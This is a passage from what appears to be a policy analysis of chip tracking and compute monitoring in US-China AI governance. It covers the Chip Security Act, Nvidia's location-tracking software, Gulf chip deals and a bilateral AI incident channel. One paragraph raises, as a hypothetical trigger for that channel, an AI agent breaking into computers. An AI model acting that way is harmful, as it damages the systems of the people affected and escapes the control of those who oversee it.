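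None of these objections is to a reciprocal arrangement. The US government could test how much reciprocity matters to China by offering to report the location of chips in the United States on the same terms. If China still refused, its complaints about surveillance would look less like a reaction to export controls and more like a general objection to disclosure.

### What China has said about governing AI

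China's official texts support international rules for AI but do not propose inspections. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for discussing an international institution within the United Nations. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The Chinese government's July 2025 action plan, published five days before the H20 summons, promotes shared standards for computing power. Neither text calls on states to declare their chips.

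These texts resemble China's nuclear policy, which also states principles without disclosing numbers. But a government that had not considered inspection would have written much the same general principles, and the texts contain no refusal of inspection that could be counted.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the September 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for research on ways for states to verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. No officials signed the statement, and it did not commit China to anything.

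Expert support of this kind has been a poor predictor of Chinese policy on nuclear weapons. The government has not, for example, followed Wu Riqiang's advice to publish a ceiling on its arsenal. But the scientists' support does show that the subject is open to discussion in China, which would matter if negotiators needed Chinese engineers to help build monitoring equipment.

### The Chip Security Act

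The United States has done more than any other government to monitor chips, though only chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, early December 2026) that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

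The department could choose from several methods. A House committee's version from March 2026 included periodic on-site audits among them and gave the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, argues that "periodic" visits need not be random. An owner who knows the date of an audit can bring the missing chips back for that day. Companies could also attest to where their chips are, or the chips could send signals that reveal their location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged signals the cheapest method, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

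In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the opposite in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

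Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive less than three weeks earlier in a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board had reinstated him a week before the announcement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the world's AI chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, so Nvidia has not yet shown that the software works on a large scale. Trade associations had already asked for validation "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that nobody can test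 a system on that scale without deploying it.

Commercial interest explains the industry's resistance better than technical doubt does. Trackers could cost Nvidia sales if smugglers stop buying its chips or honest customers distrust them. Nvidia also disputes that the problem is large, and told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was "insignificant" compared with the capacity China already had. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is significant, but it includes chips that nobody has caught.

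Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. China's regulator warned in 2025 about chips that outsiders could switch off. A chip that stopped working without an American licence would make that fear much more reasonable, and could make China less willing to accept chip-based monitoring even under a treaty.

### Oversight of American laboratories

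American officials are much less enthusiastic about outsiders monitoring American companies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was rejecting international governance in general and did not address any particular proposal for inspections. A year later, after meeting Xi in Washington, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

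The United States is a democracy and the strongest country in AI, so neither its regime nor weakness would explain its resistance to compute monitoring. American officials say they are protecting the country's lead, much as the United States protected its biodefence research when it rejected inspections in 2001.

American companies already give a foreign regulator some of the information that compute monitoring would collect. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe must notify the European Commission if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform that many in about a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The companies, not inspectors, supply the figures. American officials dislike such regulation, and Vice-President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not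 accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. But the companies want European customers, so the EU has some of the same leverage over them that the United States has over countries that need chips.

### Buyers that accept American terms

The Gulf states have accepted American conditions to buy advanced chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, with security assurances backed by the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to guard against the diversion of American technology. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.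 Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out in its announcement.

The Gulf monarchies did not resist these terms, which fits the weakness explanation better than the regime explanation. But their need for the chips explains their consent more directly. Both governments badly wanted the chips and had no equally good supplier, and there is no sign that either agreed to more monitoring than the United States required.

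The five countries in the November rule have little room to let their political system or their fear of a rival shape their response. The United States imposed the same licence requirement on all of them, from Brazil, an electoral democracy, to Singapore, where one party has governed for decades. Malaysia had already begun in July 2025 to require a permit for re-exporting American AI chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region" but that his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get approval.

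India and the governments of Britain and France have made no comparable agreement on monitoring, so the two explanations' predictions about them remain untested.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His aims for the dialogue, as given in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), do not include checking chips or data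 centres.

An incident channel is a form of transparency in which each government decides what to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that the United States and China would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger for using the channel. The victim might discover such a break-in anyway, which would give the other government a reason to admit it. But a dangerous failure inside a laboratory might go unnoticed abroad, so the channel offers no way to tell whether a government has kept quiet about one.

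Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's summary also promised more cooperation on AI (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

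Compute monitoring could do little to check the promise about military decisions. A chip performs the same calculations whether or not an officer approves the result, so an inspector would need to see orders and command procedures, which are among the best-guarded secrets of any armed force. Like China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, the agreement is a statement of intentions that reveals nothing about capabilities, so both governments could accept it whatever they had to hide.

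Neither government's public account of the meeting mentions verification. This is only weak evidence that nobody raised it, because governments leave contentious subjects out of such summaries. According to *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a news report reposted on HeadTopics, China's summary also omitted chip controls, although the new American rule was only three days old. Still, neither government has claimed credit for proposing monitoring or blamed the other for rejecting it, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1950s.

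### How the explanations score

China's 2026 objections fit the weakness explanation only if a vulnerable chip supply counts as weakness. Even then, the objections concern what the United States will sell, and China could object to losing chips with no secret to protect. The scores below therefore separate what each explanation predicts from the motive that best accounts for the response.

| Response | Does weakness predict it? | Does the political system predict it? | More direct explanation |
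|---|---|---|---|
| China questions Nvidia about the H20 | Yes for remote shutdown, no for tracking legal sales | Only if China feared a leak of data | Distrust of a rival's hardware, and a wish to sell Chinese chips |
| Chinese state media attack hidden trackers | Yes, because China relies partly on smuggled chips | No clear prediction | Almost any government would object |
| China condemns the 2026 bills and rule | Yes, if dependence on a rival's chips counts | No | Export-control coercion |
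| American chip companies resist tracking | No | Partly, because private owners can oppose the government | Commercial interest |
| The United States rejects international control of AI | No | No | Protecting a technological lead |
| Gulf states accept American security terms | Yes, because the United States is not their rival | No | They need the chips |
| China and the United States agree to an incident channel | No clear prediction, because it need not expose capabilities | No clear prediction, because each government chooses what to report | Shared fear of accidents |
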